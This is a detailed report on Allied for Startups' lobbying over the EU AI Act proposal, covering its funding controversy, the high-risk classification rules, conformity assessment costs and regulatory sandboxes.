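# Allied for Startups' lobbying on the EU AI Act proposal, 2021–2022

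## Allied for Startups and its first response to the proposal

Allied for Startups (AFS) is a network of startup associations with an office in Brussels. It lobbies European Union (EU) institutions, and governments elsewhere, on laws that affect young technology firms. One of these is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Between those dates, the European Parliament and national governments rewrote much of the text, while companies, campaign groups and trade associations tried to influence it. AFS published its first response the day after the proposal appeared. Its demands concerned which AI systems the law should cover, how firms should check their products, what help small firms should get and, later, whether the law should apply to general-purpose AI, which has no single intended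 use and can do many tasks and be built into many products.

### Members, staff and budget

Allied for Startups' *Shaping policy, empowering innovation* traces the network to 2013, when its founder, Melissa Blaustein, was working in Paris and met four other people who had been at the same startup policy event in London. The network began with 14 member associations and now has more than 40. Documents give the count as 46 in November 2019, "over 40" in July 2020 and "over 45" in April 2021.

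Startups belong to Allied for Startups (AFS) only indirectly, through its member organisations. In the EU's register of lobbyists, whose data LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)* reproduces, AFS describes its members as regional and national trade associations, charities and non-profit organisations that represent startups, entrepreneurs and investors. For example, one German association in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, has 1,034 members, 1,015 of them companies or other organisations, and lists AFS as one of seven bodies to which it belongs. A founder's complaint therefore passes through a national association and then AFS before it reaches an official in Brussels, so the claim that AFS speaks for startups depends on how well both organisations relay startups' views.

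AFS opened its Brussels office in July 2015 and joined the EU register that September. Tech.eu's *Represent! Allied For Startups launches first advocacy office in Brussels* reported that it hired Lenard Koschwitz, a former adviser to a member of the European Parliament (MEP), as director for European affairs. Benedikt Blomeyer was its main voice on AI. According to Allied for Startups (2020), Blomeyer joined as a policy officer in 2016, became manager for European affairs in November 2018 and was promoted again in July 2020. By April 2021 Blomeyer was EU policy director.

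For 2020 AFS declared lobbying costs of between €100,000 and €199,999 and four lobbyists, equivalent to three full-time staff. This was modest for the sector. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021) counted 612 companies, groups and business associations that lobbied the EU on digital policy, and found that about three-quarters of the companies had budgets below €200,000. Google, the biggest spender, had a budget of €5.75 million, about 29 times the top of AFS's range. LobbyFacts warned that AFS's figures looked unusually high and that AFS might have over-declared them. Critics later brought the opposite complaint, that AFS had declared too small a budget.

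### The dispute over whom AFS speaks for

Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy, and LobbyControl, a German organisation with similar aims, regard AFS as a front group for the largest technology companies. In their view, it lobbies in the name of small firms while serving the large ones that fund it. Schyns (2023), in the Corporate Europe Observatory report *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, named Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among AFS's sponsors and wrote that observers found its positions closely aligned with those of Big Tech. The Dutch research organisation SOMO also names Amazon as a sponsor, and reports in *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying* that policymakers or former employees have criticised AFS and two similar groups for echoing their funders' views.

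According to Schyns, AFS says that its sponsors have no voting rights and that it forms all its positions in consultation with its member associations.

In October 2022, three social-democrat MEPs, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, filed complaints with the EU's lobbying watchdog against Google, Amazon, Meta and five lobby groups, including AFS. The complaints concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, the MEPs accused the large companies of giving money and instructions to groups that then presented themselves to lawmakers as representatives of small business. Every company on the EU's lobbying register agrees to a code of conduct that forbids obstructing the register. Tang told Lomas (2022), in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*,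 that a company obstructs the register when it has another organisation lobby on its behalf. Inés Moreno-Alonso replied for AFS that all its member associations vote each year on the mandate that sets its priorities, and that AFS had been on the register since 2015 and complied fully with the rules. Four months later, Schyns wrote that there had been no public follow-up to the MEPs' claims.

In October 2025, LobbyControl (2025) shared a post making a more concrete charge. It said that AFS had under-reported its lobbying budget "for years" and that the EU register, acting on a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had forced it to correct its entry. The post does not give the corrected amounts or the years they cover, so it is unclear whether AFS had to change its declared figure for 2020. When Corporate Europe Observatory criticised AFS again, over a planned consumer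 law, the Digital Fairness Act, Allied for Startups (2026) defended its position on the law but did not discuss its sponsors or budget.

A false budget declaration makes AFS a less reliable source on its own finances, but it does not show that sponsors wrote its policy. AFS's defence, however, addresses only formal control. Some 40 associations vote each year on a general mandate, which leaves the staff to decide which clauses to fight and how to word their arguments, and a sponsor without a vote can still influence an organisation that needs its money. The similarity between AFS's positions and those of Google or Microsoft is also weak evidence of sponsor influence, since a startup that builds its product on a large company's AI model may want the same rule for its own reasons. The share of AFS's income that comes from the five companies would help to settle the question, but AFS's replies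 do not give it.

### The Commission proposal

The law that AFS was responding to sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Schyns sets out four tiers, following a diagram by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body:

| Tier | Rule in the proposal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Ban | Social scoring, manipulative systems, some facial recognition |
| High risk | Conformity assessment before sale | AI in education, employment, justice, immigration and law enforcement |
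| Limited risk | Transparency towards the people affected | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition |
| Minimal risk | Voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters, video games |

Most of the obligations applied to high-risk systems, which Schyns estimates make up 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. They fell mainly on the provider, the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life, meet quality criteria for its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It also had to give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it needed a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Depending on the product, either the provider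 or an independent organisation did the check. After the sale, the provider had to keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

Whether a firm had these duties depended on the use of its system, not the size of its staff. A five-person company that sold software for ranking job applicants had the same basic list of duties as a multinational. The proposal contained some relief for small providers, including access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them.

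The Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Each settles its own version of the Commission's text before the two negotiate a common one. The Council's first compromise text, in November 2021, added general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and proposed requirements for such systems. The Czech Republic chaired it in the second half, and the governments adopted their negotiating position, called the general approach, on 6 December 2022.

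The Parliament moved more slowly. In December 2021 it appointed two MEPs to lead the work: Brando Benifei, a social democrat from the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), and Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal from the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE). MEPs had filed thousands of amendments by the June 2022 deadline, and the Parliament was still negotiating its position in February 2023. Lobby groups therefore had nearly two years to seek changes to the wording in both the Parliament and the Council.

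### What AFS wanted before there was a bill

AFS had worked out the core of its argument by late 2019. In 2018, the Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which Schyns describes as dominated by industry representatives. The group drew up a pilot assessment list for "trustworthy AI", a set of questions developers could use to check their own systems. In November 2019, after consulting 46 member associations, AFS sent the group a two-page letter about the list, signed by Blomeyer. AFS wrote that the goal of the list should be to "reduce the cost of building and ...".

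The letter gives two reasons why startups needed special attention. They have less time and money than large corporations to spend on policy debates, and in many of them the founder also runs compliance, operations and personnel. They also make new things by definition, so questions written for existing products may not fit theirs. AFS thought four questions needed more explanation, including whether the developer had considered risks to the environment or to animals, and whether the developer had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment where a use could harm those rights. AFS wanted the group to concentrate on matters specific to AI, such as data bias and explainability, and suggested that questions about good product design did not belong in the list, especially where other laws already dealt with them. It also proposed arranging the questions by stage of product development,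 so that a founder could see early which ones applied.

These practical suggestions concerned a voluntary form, but by the following autumn binding rules were expected. The Commission had published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and EU policymakers were discussing voluntary labels for low-risk applications and pre-sale requirements for high-risk ones. In its blog post *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (29 October 2020), AFS asked whether the coming law would be a "net-incentive" for startups to grow in the EU or would push founders to build their companies elsewhere. It complained that the debate in Brussels dwelt on harm, and it wanted founders to be able to enter every sector, including high-risk ones such as healthcare and mobility.

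"Net incentive" is a demanding standard. Even a law well matched to the risks it addresses can fail to meet it, because most safety rules cost firms something and make a market slightly less attractive to enter. AFS did say that a single set of rules for the whole EU might offset these costs by making it easier to sell an AI product across borders, but it did not estimate the gain or the costs.

### The press release of 22 April 2021

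AFS's first statement on the text of the proposal, *Designing Artificial Intelligence requirements that consider startups* (2021), is a single page and friendly in tone. AFS welcomed the proposal and the effort to harmonise rules across Europe. It supported the regulatory sandboxes and the measures to lower the burden on startups, arguing that founders working on high-risk applications look for "regulatory certainty and simplicity". It did not call for the bill to be withdrawn, the high-risk tier to be dropped or startups to be exempted.

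AFS's warnings were more general than its praise. It saw a risk of "regulatory complexity" and of a "heavy regulatory load" that would put European startups at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere. It wrote that avoiding this would be a key measure of the law's success.

AFS left a step out of its argument about competitors. The proposal applied to any provider that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever it was based, so an American startup selling in Germany would have the same duties as a German one. Any disadvantage for European startups would have to come from where firms sell first. A European startup usually starts in its home market, so it would have to comply when it is smallest, whereas an American one could build up customers and capital at home before it had to comply. This is plausible for some firms, but how much it matters depends on the cost of compliance, for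 which AFS gave no figure.

Blomeyer said it was critical to identify high-risk applications, address them specifically and keep the effect on the wider ecosystem small. For AFS, Blomeyer said, the key question about the law was "whether it is proportionate to the potential risks that AI poses" while letting European startups share in the benefits.

Few people in the debate would have rejected this test in principle. Proportionality is a general rule of EU law, under which a measure may not go further than its aim requires, and the Commission had defended its four tiers in the same terms. Blomeyer's version also weighs the opportunities of startups. But the test does not determine how much burden a given risk justifies, so people who accepted it could still disagree about whether the same text required too much or too little. Schyns notes that more than a hundred non-governmental organisations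 argued that the bans and the high-risk duties did not go far enough to protect fundamental rights.

In its release a day after the proposal, AFS did not name any article it wanted changed or propose any wording. It also did not mention general-purpose AI, which later became its main subject.

### Consultation, meetings and later statements

The Commission took public comments on the proposal until 6 August 2021, but it is unconfirmed whether AFS sent a submission. LobbyFacts counted nine meetings between AFS and the Commission, based on data available in September 2021. The total is not broken down by subject, so it is unclear how many concerned AI, which AFS listed as one of more than a dozen interests, alongside taxation, copyright and digital health.

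For the Parliament, Schyns collected 1,012 meetings on AI that MEPs had recorded with 551 different lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google came first with 28. AFS is not among the ten most frequent visitors, a list that ends with organisations at nine meetings each. This is a weak guide to how much AFS lobbied, since only the MEPs in charge of a bill had to report their meetings and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not. Council diplomats had no duty to declare any. AFS's case on the Act is therefore easiest to follow in what it published or signed:

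- **22 April 2021:** the press release on the Commission proposal.
- **Early 2022:** "What do startups need from the Artificial Intelligence Act?", a blog post with its priorities for lawmakers.
- **September 2022:** its signature, which Schyns reports, on a letter by the software industry association BSA against the Council's plans for general-purpose AI.
- **Early 2022 to January 2023:** five further blog posts, which Allied for Startups lists in order but without dates. They cover the threat that rules on general-purpose AI pose to a risk-based law, AFS's part in the debate since the White Paper, the competing approaches to general-purpose AI in Parliament and Council, an explanation of what such AI is, and a survey of more than 100 AI startups and 15 venture capital firms.

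## The definition of AI and the high-risk categories

Whether a firm had duties under the proposal depended mainly on Article 3, which defined an AI system, and Article 6, which determined which AI systems were high-risk. The law did not apply to products that did not meet the definition. AFS argued about the high-risk rules, but its known statements on the Act contain no objection to the definition.

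### The definition of AI

The Commission defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from Annex I and could generate outputs such as content, predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people. A Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces this wording. Legal AIR's *AI according to the European Commission* describes the annex's three sections, which covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

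The proposal's definition of AI included statistical methods, which many ordinary programs use, so a sales forecast in a spreadsheet could count as the output of an AI system. Seven national AI associations, including KI Bundesverband in Germany and Hub France IA, called the definition "too broad" in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and wrote that it could cover almost any existing or future software. But they also wanted the bans and high-risk duties to cover other techniques with the same effect, because a firm could otherwise escape the law by building the same product without the listed methods, and a shorter list would make that easier.

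AFS did not mention the definition of AI in its press release of April 2021, its 2022 priorities post or its open letter of June 2023, *Ensuring a fair and proportionate AI Act for startups* (2023). It came closest in *AI Act & startups* (2022), where it complained that the Council had "very broadly defined" general-purpose AI, a different term with its own definition.

The Council's general approach of December 2022 moved partly towards the Forum's position. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), governments narrowed the definition to systems developed through machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from simpler software. The final Act dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions,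 content, recommendations or decisions.

Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) argues that this definition is still very broad, because "varying levels of autonomy" may include low ones and almost any program turns input into content. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, defends a broad definition, arguing that it should be clear, cover future technology and be impossible to change outside the EU's legislative process. The proposal did not meet the last condition, because it let the Commission amend Annex I itself. The final text does, but its scope now depends heavily on the meaning of "infers". The Commission issued guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 (Wantz, Baskaya and colleagues, *Defining AI under the EU AI Act*).

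### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route to high-risk status was through existing product safety law. Algolia's *Article 6* reproduces the proposed text, which set two conditions. The AI system had to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as those on medical devices or toys. Those laws also had to require an outside body to assess the product before sale. An AI system in a toy that the manufacturer could check itself was therefore not high-risk by this route. The final Act keeps both conditions, as the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* confirms, but it lists the product laws in Annex I, which in the proposal listed AI techniques.

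The other route to high-risk status was Annex III, which listed particular uses under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The education uses were deciding who is admitted to an institution and assessing students. The essential services uses included judging creditworthiness and eligibility for welfare benefits.

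In *What do startups need from the Artificial Intelligence Act?* (early 2022), AFS asked lawmakers to consider the use case when deciding whether a system was high-risk. "Innovation in high-risk field is not akin to a high-risk use," it wrote. It argued that looking only at the sector would discourage startups from entering fields such as healthcare and education.

The proposal already worked largely as Allied for Startups (AFS) wanted. It treated software that marked entrance exams as high-risk, but did not treat a vocabulary app as high-risk merely because it was used in education. Healthcare, AFS's other example, was not a heading in Annex III. The objection fits the discussion before the proposal better, though even then, in October 2020, AFS had written that classification could depend on "the sector and the intended use".

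AFS had a stronger point when it asked, in the same passage, for more clarity about the uses, because a firm can know its use case without knowing its risk class. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups, gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it takes employees' characteristics into account. Software that predicts when machines need maintenance may likewise be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine, which is critical infrastructure. A startup selling one program to several kinds of customer could fall into both classes.

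### Radiobotics and Corti

In February 2020, Allied for Startups (AFS) and the Danish Entrepreneurs Association brought the founders of two health startups to the European Parliament. Radiobotics was building machine-learning algorithms to support radiologists, and Corti was helping medical professionals diagnose illnesses during emergency calls. AFS wrote in *What AI Startup Entrepreneurs think about the EU AI Whitepaper* (2020) that the rules then under discussion would make both startups high-risk "since they operate in the health space".

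Under the 2021 proposal, Radiobotics' software would very probably have been high-risk by the product route. Annex II listed the Medical Device Regulation, which treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is generally in Class IIa or higher, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to check products.

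Whether Corti's system would have been high-risk depends on the purpose for which the company sold it. Software that suggests a diagnosis to the person taking the call would probably have been a medical device, and therefore high-risk. Annex III of the proposal also listed systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise calls for help, so a version sold for that purpose would have been high-risk whether or not it was a medical device. The final Act added systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, which is closer to what Corti's system did.

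So AFS was probably right about both companies, but not for the reason it gave. A German health startup interviewed for Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) shows the difference. It was developing a system that predicts dangerous rises in brain pressure in intensive care, a Class IIa device and therefore high-risk. It had also trained a model to forecast how many blood bags a hospital would need each day. That model served the same hospitals, but it diagnosed nobody and matched no use in Annex III, so it would probably have escaped both routes. (The startup had already abandoned it, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no means of giving it access to the training data.)

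The founders at the Parliament were already heavily regulated, and AFS reported that they did not necessarily oppose regulation as long as the guidance was clear. For companies like theirs, the AI Act's duties would come on top of medical device law. The brain-pressure startup said certification under that law cost €300,000 to €400,000 and took about 12 months, and it could not estimate what the AI Act would add.

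### Calls for a longer list and the exemption that followed

Civil society groups thought Annex III was too short. In Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (30 November 2021), 114 organisations asked for new headings on healthcare and insurance. They also wanted the list to cover predictive analytics of migration and all systems that use physical, physiological or behavioural data. The proposal allowed the Commission to add uses later, but only under the eight existing headings. The groups wanted the Commission to be able to add headings too.

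The groups, like AFS, stressed context. They objected that a system's risk depends on the setting in which an organisation uses it, so lawmakers cannot fully determine it in advance. AFS concluded that some systems in sensitive fields should be exempt from the high-risk duties, while the groups concluded that the high-risk list had to grow as new harms appeared. They also wanted organisations using high-risk AI, as well as those developing it, to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The final Act gave the groups part of what they wanted. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients, but it has no general heading for healthcare.

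Both the Council and the Parliament added an exemption from the high-risk categories. The Council's version excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision. Under the Parliament's version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer who thought its system posed no such risk would notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

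Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
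- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption does not cover software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics. It also does not cover products that are high-risk under safety law, which probably include Radiobotics' products.

In Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations urged lawmakers to drop the exemption, which they attributed to lobbying by Big Tech and other industry players. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, that authorities lacked the resources to check, and that careful developers would lose out to unscrupulous ones. The Act as adopted in 2024 only partly addresses these objections. It requires the provider to document its assessment and register the system, and authorities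 can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Parliament had proposed making providers wait for an authority's response before selling, but the Act does not require this.

The groups also predicted "high legal uncertainty", which was also AFS's complaint about the high-risk rules. The exemption can save a small firm a lot of work, but the firm must first make a legal judgement about terms such as "preparatory". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help with classification and, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, cover the exemption. However, they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

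### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. Startup bodies disputed this in December 2022 with the survey that contained the brain-pressure case. The appliedAI Initiative in Munich initiated and published the survey with six national AI associations and three entrepreneurship centres. Allied for Startups was not among them, but its *How would regulating general purpose AI impact startups?* (2023) cited one of the survey's figures, on general-purpose AI. Four of the six associations had signed the European AI Forum's criticism of the proposal, directly or through a parent body.

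Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, 113 AI startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden answered a questionnaire. Each placed its main product in a risk class, using Annexes II and III as a guide. Hub France IA and its partners concluded from the answers that 33 to 50 per cent of the systems would be high-risk. The Council's narrower definition of AI would have exempted few of these firms, since 96 per cent said they developed systems that met a very similar definition.

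The survey figure is less reliable than it appears. The sponsors acknowledged that they had reached only a fraction of Europe's AI startups and did not know how well respondents understood the Act; 35 per cent had not familiarised themselves with it before. They described no random sampling, and firms worried about the law may have been more willing to reply. The questionnaire also did not mention the Council's planned exemption. Above all, the Commission's estimate covers all AI applications, including the many routine ones inside large companies, while the survey covers the main products of startups, so both figures could be right.

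Of the 63 startups that answered the question about cost, half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth expected to pay more. This closely matches the Commission's estimates of €159,000 to €330,050, but respondents had read those estimates just before giving their own. A French firm with four staff replied that the cost was "not estimable".

The responses from the 15 venture capital firms are even weaker evidence. Of the firms that answered the question, 73 per cent, or ten or eleven firms, expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. They had first read in the questionnaire that about 38 per cent of startups would be high-risk and another 17 per cent might be, which could have made their answers more pessimistic.

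The later appliedAI study classified startups from public descriptions instead of asking founders to classify themselves. Researchers gathered descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups, had five language models vote on the risk class of each use, and then had two people review the results. They could not classify 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, they found 142, or 25.4 per cent, to be high-risk. The models alone had put 197 startups, about 35 per cent, in that class, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class.

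This study is better evidence than the survey, but it also leans towards a high share. appliedAI Institute for Europe classified each startup by its riskiest use, so a firm with one high-risk product and five harmless ones counted as high-risk. It did not apply the exemption in Article 6(3). The Bavarian digital ministry funded the study, and the institute is a sister organisation of the survey's publisher. Even if none of the 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, the share would still have been 23 per cent.

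The high-risk rules probably affect the firms AFS represents more often than one would expect from the Commission's figure. That does not make the rules too broad, because the German study found high-risk startups concentrated in health, transport and human resources, where a faulty system can injure people or deprive them of a job.

### Data sets "free of errors and complete"

Respondents to the 2022 survey rated data governance and risk management as the hardest of the high-risk requirements. Article 10(3) of the proposal required training, validation and testing data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In its most precise criticism of the proposal, Allied for Startups replied that error-free and complete data sets were "almost impossible to achieve in practice".

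Hardly any provider could meet the requirement if it was read literally. A hospital's X-ray archive contains wrong diagnoses, and no archive includes every kind of patient. The proposal's preamble set a milder standard, that data be sufficiently free of errors and complete for the system's purpose, but the article had no such qualification. The European AI Forum had called Article 10(3) "unrealistic" months before AFS did, giving the further reason that even representative data can mislead and that bias can arise from any data set.

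The Council's general approach made the data requirements more technically feasible. The final Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose. This removes the impossible standard that AFS had criticised, because a provider can now comply with imperfect data. The provider must still examine the data for biases, identify gaps that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. Article 10 does not specify what "the best extent possible" means for a very small company.

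## Conformity assessment, regulatory sandboxes and help for small firms

AFS thought the conformity assessment for high-risk systems could take too long. It asked lawmakers for faster procedures and for regulatory sandboxes that startups could enter easily.

### Who checks the system

Under Article 43 of the Commission proposal, the provider did the check itself for nearly all the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and education. This self-assessment had four steps:

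1. The provider set up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports, and confirmed that it met the proposal's rules.
2. It examined its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system met each requirement.
3. It confirmed that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale matched the documentation.
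4. It signed a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the system and registered it in an EU database.

No outside body had to approve the file, although national authorities could ask for it later.

Some providers needed a notified body. A firm selling remote biometric identification could assess its own system only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and none existed for these requirements when the Commission made its proposal. For products such as medical devices, the AI requirements became part of the outside assessment that safety law already required. The notified body audited the quality management system and reviewed the technical documentation. It could examine the training data, ask for more evidence or tests and, where necessary, see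 the source code. A substantial change to the system required a new assessment, whether the provider or a notified body carried it out.

### Certification in under four weeks

In its 2022 priorities post, Allied for Startups wrote that getting a certificate can take "up to 6 months or a year" and that the procedure can put a small startup out of business. It wanted fast tracks that would let startups use a sandbox, or have an AI system certified, "in less than four weeks".

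AFS's argument about certification delays is sound for a firm that cannot sell anything until it is certified. If such a firm had eight staff and spent €50,000 a month, a six-month wait would cost it €300,000, and a four-week wait about €46,000. AFS gave no source for its figure of six to twelve months, but the German brain-pressure startup in the December 2022 survey reported a similar wait for medical certification.

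However, most firms with an Annex III system did not have to wait for a certificate. A startup selling software that ranks job applicants might need months to write its documentation, but no authority could shorten that time by working faster. The demand for a deadline made more sense for biometric firms and makers of regulated products, such as Radiobotics. Even for Radiobotics, a deadline in the AI Act would have done little, because the AI check was to be part of the medical device assessment. The EU would also have had to change medical device law to get a diagnostic tool into hospitals in four weeks.

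Four weeks looks feasible if one counts only working time. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) allowed 1 to 2.5 days for a notified body to review the documentation of each product, plus an audit of the quality management system, whose length depended on the number of staff. If the wait lasts several months, the rest of it is probably due to queues, questions from the notified body and the time the firm takes to answer them.

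Notified bodies also lacked people who could do this work. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the research behind the Commission's figures, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reported that notified bodies rarely if ever carried out type examinations of medical devices containing software, because they lacked the expertise, could not test software exhaustively and feared the legal consequences of missing a harmful defect. According to the study, heavy early demand and weak competition among notified bodies would push up prices. A legal deadline would not have supplied more assessors, so notified bodies might have turned startups away or served them ahead of other applicants. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the sponsors of the December 2022 survey asked lawmakers to anticipate and remove bottlenecks in outside assessments.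 Removing them would have addressed the cause of the delay more directly than a deadline.

A faster check might also miss faults that do not appear in a firm's own summary. For example, a model trained to find fractures in X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners could look excellent on overall accuracy but miss many fractures in images from other scanners. An assessor would have to ask for results by scanner type to discover this, and the startup might have to collect new images. AFS did not say which parts of the assessment a notified body could safely shorten.

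### What the Commission expected compliance to cost

The official estimates include both a cost for each AI system and the cost of a quality management system that can serve all of a firm's products.

| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| Outside review of documentation | €3,000–7,500 per system | Providers that need a notified body |
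| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Providers that do not have one |

Renda and colleagues based their estimate of the cost per system on an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated how long meeting each of five requirements would take and multiplied the time by typical wages, which gave a total of about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the development cost. The Commission then left out human oversight (€7,764), which is mostly a cost to the user, and accuracy and robustness (€10,733), which it thought competent firms would ensure anyway. It cut the remaining €10,800 or so by roughly a third to account for other work that firms already did. Renda and colleagues estimated that conformity assessment would add a further 13.5 per cent of the investment, or about €23,000 for the same system, well above the Commission's figure for the outside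 review.

The quality management figures come from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS, the think tank that led the study, was responding to the Center for Data Innovation's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that this figure added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, and that only a firm with no existing quality management system would pay the full amount. The Commission had left quality management costs out of its own estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff explained that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, so including the cost would be "misleading".

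The assumption that firms already have a quality management system is reasonable for medical device makers, whose own law requires one, but poor for startups selling recruitment or education software. Renda and colleagues wrote that smaller firms were less likely to have such a system and that the one-off expense might deter newcomers from high-risk AI.

The startup with eight staff, whose only product ranks job applicants and cost €170,000 to develop, would assess the product itself and so pay no notified body. Meeting the requirements would cost it €6,000 to €7,000. If it also had to set up a quality management system, its total bill before the first sale would rise to between €199,000 and €337,000, more than the product cost to develop. A company like Radiobotics, which already has a quality management system, would pay €9,000 to €14,500 for the AI requirements and the outside review,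 plus the cost of adapting its system. A four-week certificate would not have helped the startup, which faces the larger new bill, because it does not use a notified body.

The upper figures may be too high for such a small firm. The proposal let providers scale the quality management system to their size, and one expert cited by Renda and colleagues expected a company of 100 people to pay €80,000 to €160,000. But the study left out external legal advice, which it found cost €250 to €1,600 an hour. Forty hours would add €10,000 to €64,000.

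Another model, by Intellera (2022), put the cost at €301,200 for a small or medium-sized AI provider, or €229,444 if it used publicly funded innovation hubs. These sums were 1.3 and 1.0 per cent of revenue, which implies a company with sales of about €23 million. The saving of almost a quarter suggests that shared services could help, but the percentages are of little use for estimating the burden on a startup with very few sales.

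### Sandboxes and the offer to small providers

Article 53 of the proposal allowed but did not require national authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes. A firm would work in a sandbox for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The authority would guide the firm on how to comply before the conformity assessment, but the sandbox would not exempt the firm from that assessment. The authority would have to suspend the work if it found a serious risk that the firm could not reduce. The firm would remain liable for harm to other people.

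Article 55 gave small providers priority access to sandboxes if they met the entry conditions. Member states also had to run awareness activities for them and, where appropriate, open a channel for their questions. Notified bodies had to reduce their fees in line with a firm's size and market. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that its support measures would not fully offset the cost of the rules.

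AFS had supported sandboxes since April 2021. In the 2022 priorities post, it asked for one in every member state, with enough resources to run smoothly and easy access for startups. AFS published another post on the Act in September 2022. The September post opens with the same sentence as the earlier one, but adds the energy crisis to COVID-19 and climate change as problems startups could help solve. It is unclear whether the rest of the post changed or repeated the four-week demand.

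In the June 2023 open letter, Allied for Startups went further. It wanted sandboxes to be free, with more consistent rules across the EU because startups often move or change their business. It also wanted a "presumption of conformity" for high-risk systems that met all the requirements on leaving a sandbox. The Parliament's draft already contained such a presumption and gave the Commission power to write common rules, so on these points Allied for Startups was partly defending text that MEPs had written.

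A presumption of conformity means that authorities treat a system as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. Under the presumption AFS requested, a startup leaving a Spanish sandbox could have relied on the Spanish authority's conclusion if a German authority later questioned its product. The presumption would have had this practical effect even though AFS limited its request to systems that met all the requirements, which would be lawful anyway.

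### What the Council and the final Act provided

The Council's general approach left sandboxes optional. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes substantial changes to the innovation rules, including permission for unsupervised real-world tests and limited exemptions for smaller companies. One exemption would have freed most microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and low turnover or assets) from the requirement to have a quality management system. This would have helped a startup with eight staff far more than faster certification.

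On sandboxes, the final Act came closer to AFS's requests than the Council had:

| AFS's request | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Certification in under four weeks | No general deadline for notified bodies |
| Sandbox entry in under four weeks | A decision within three months |
| A sandbox in every member state | At least one each by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states |
| Enough resources | A duty on member states to provide them |
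| Free entry | Free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs |
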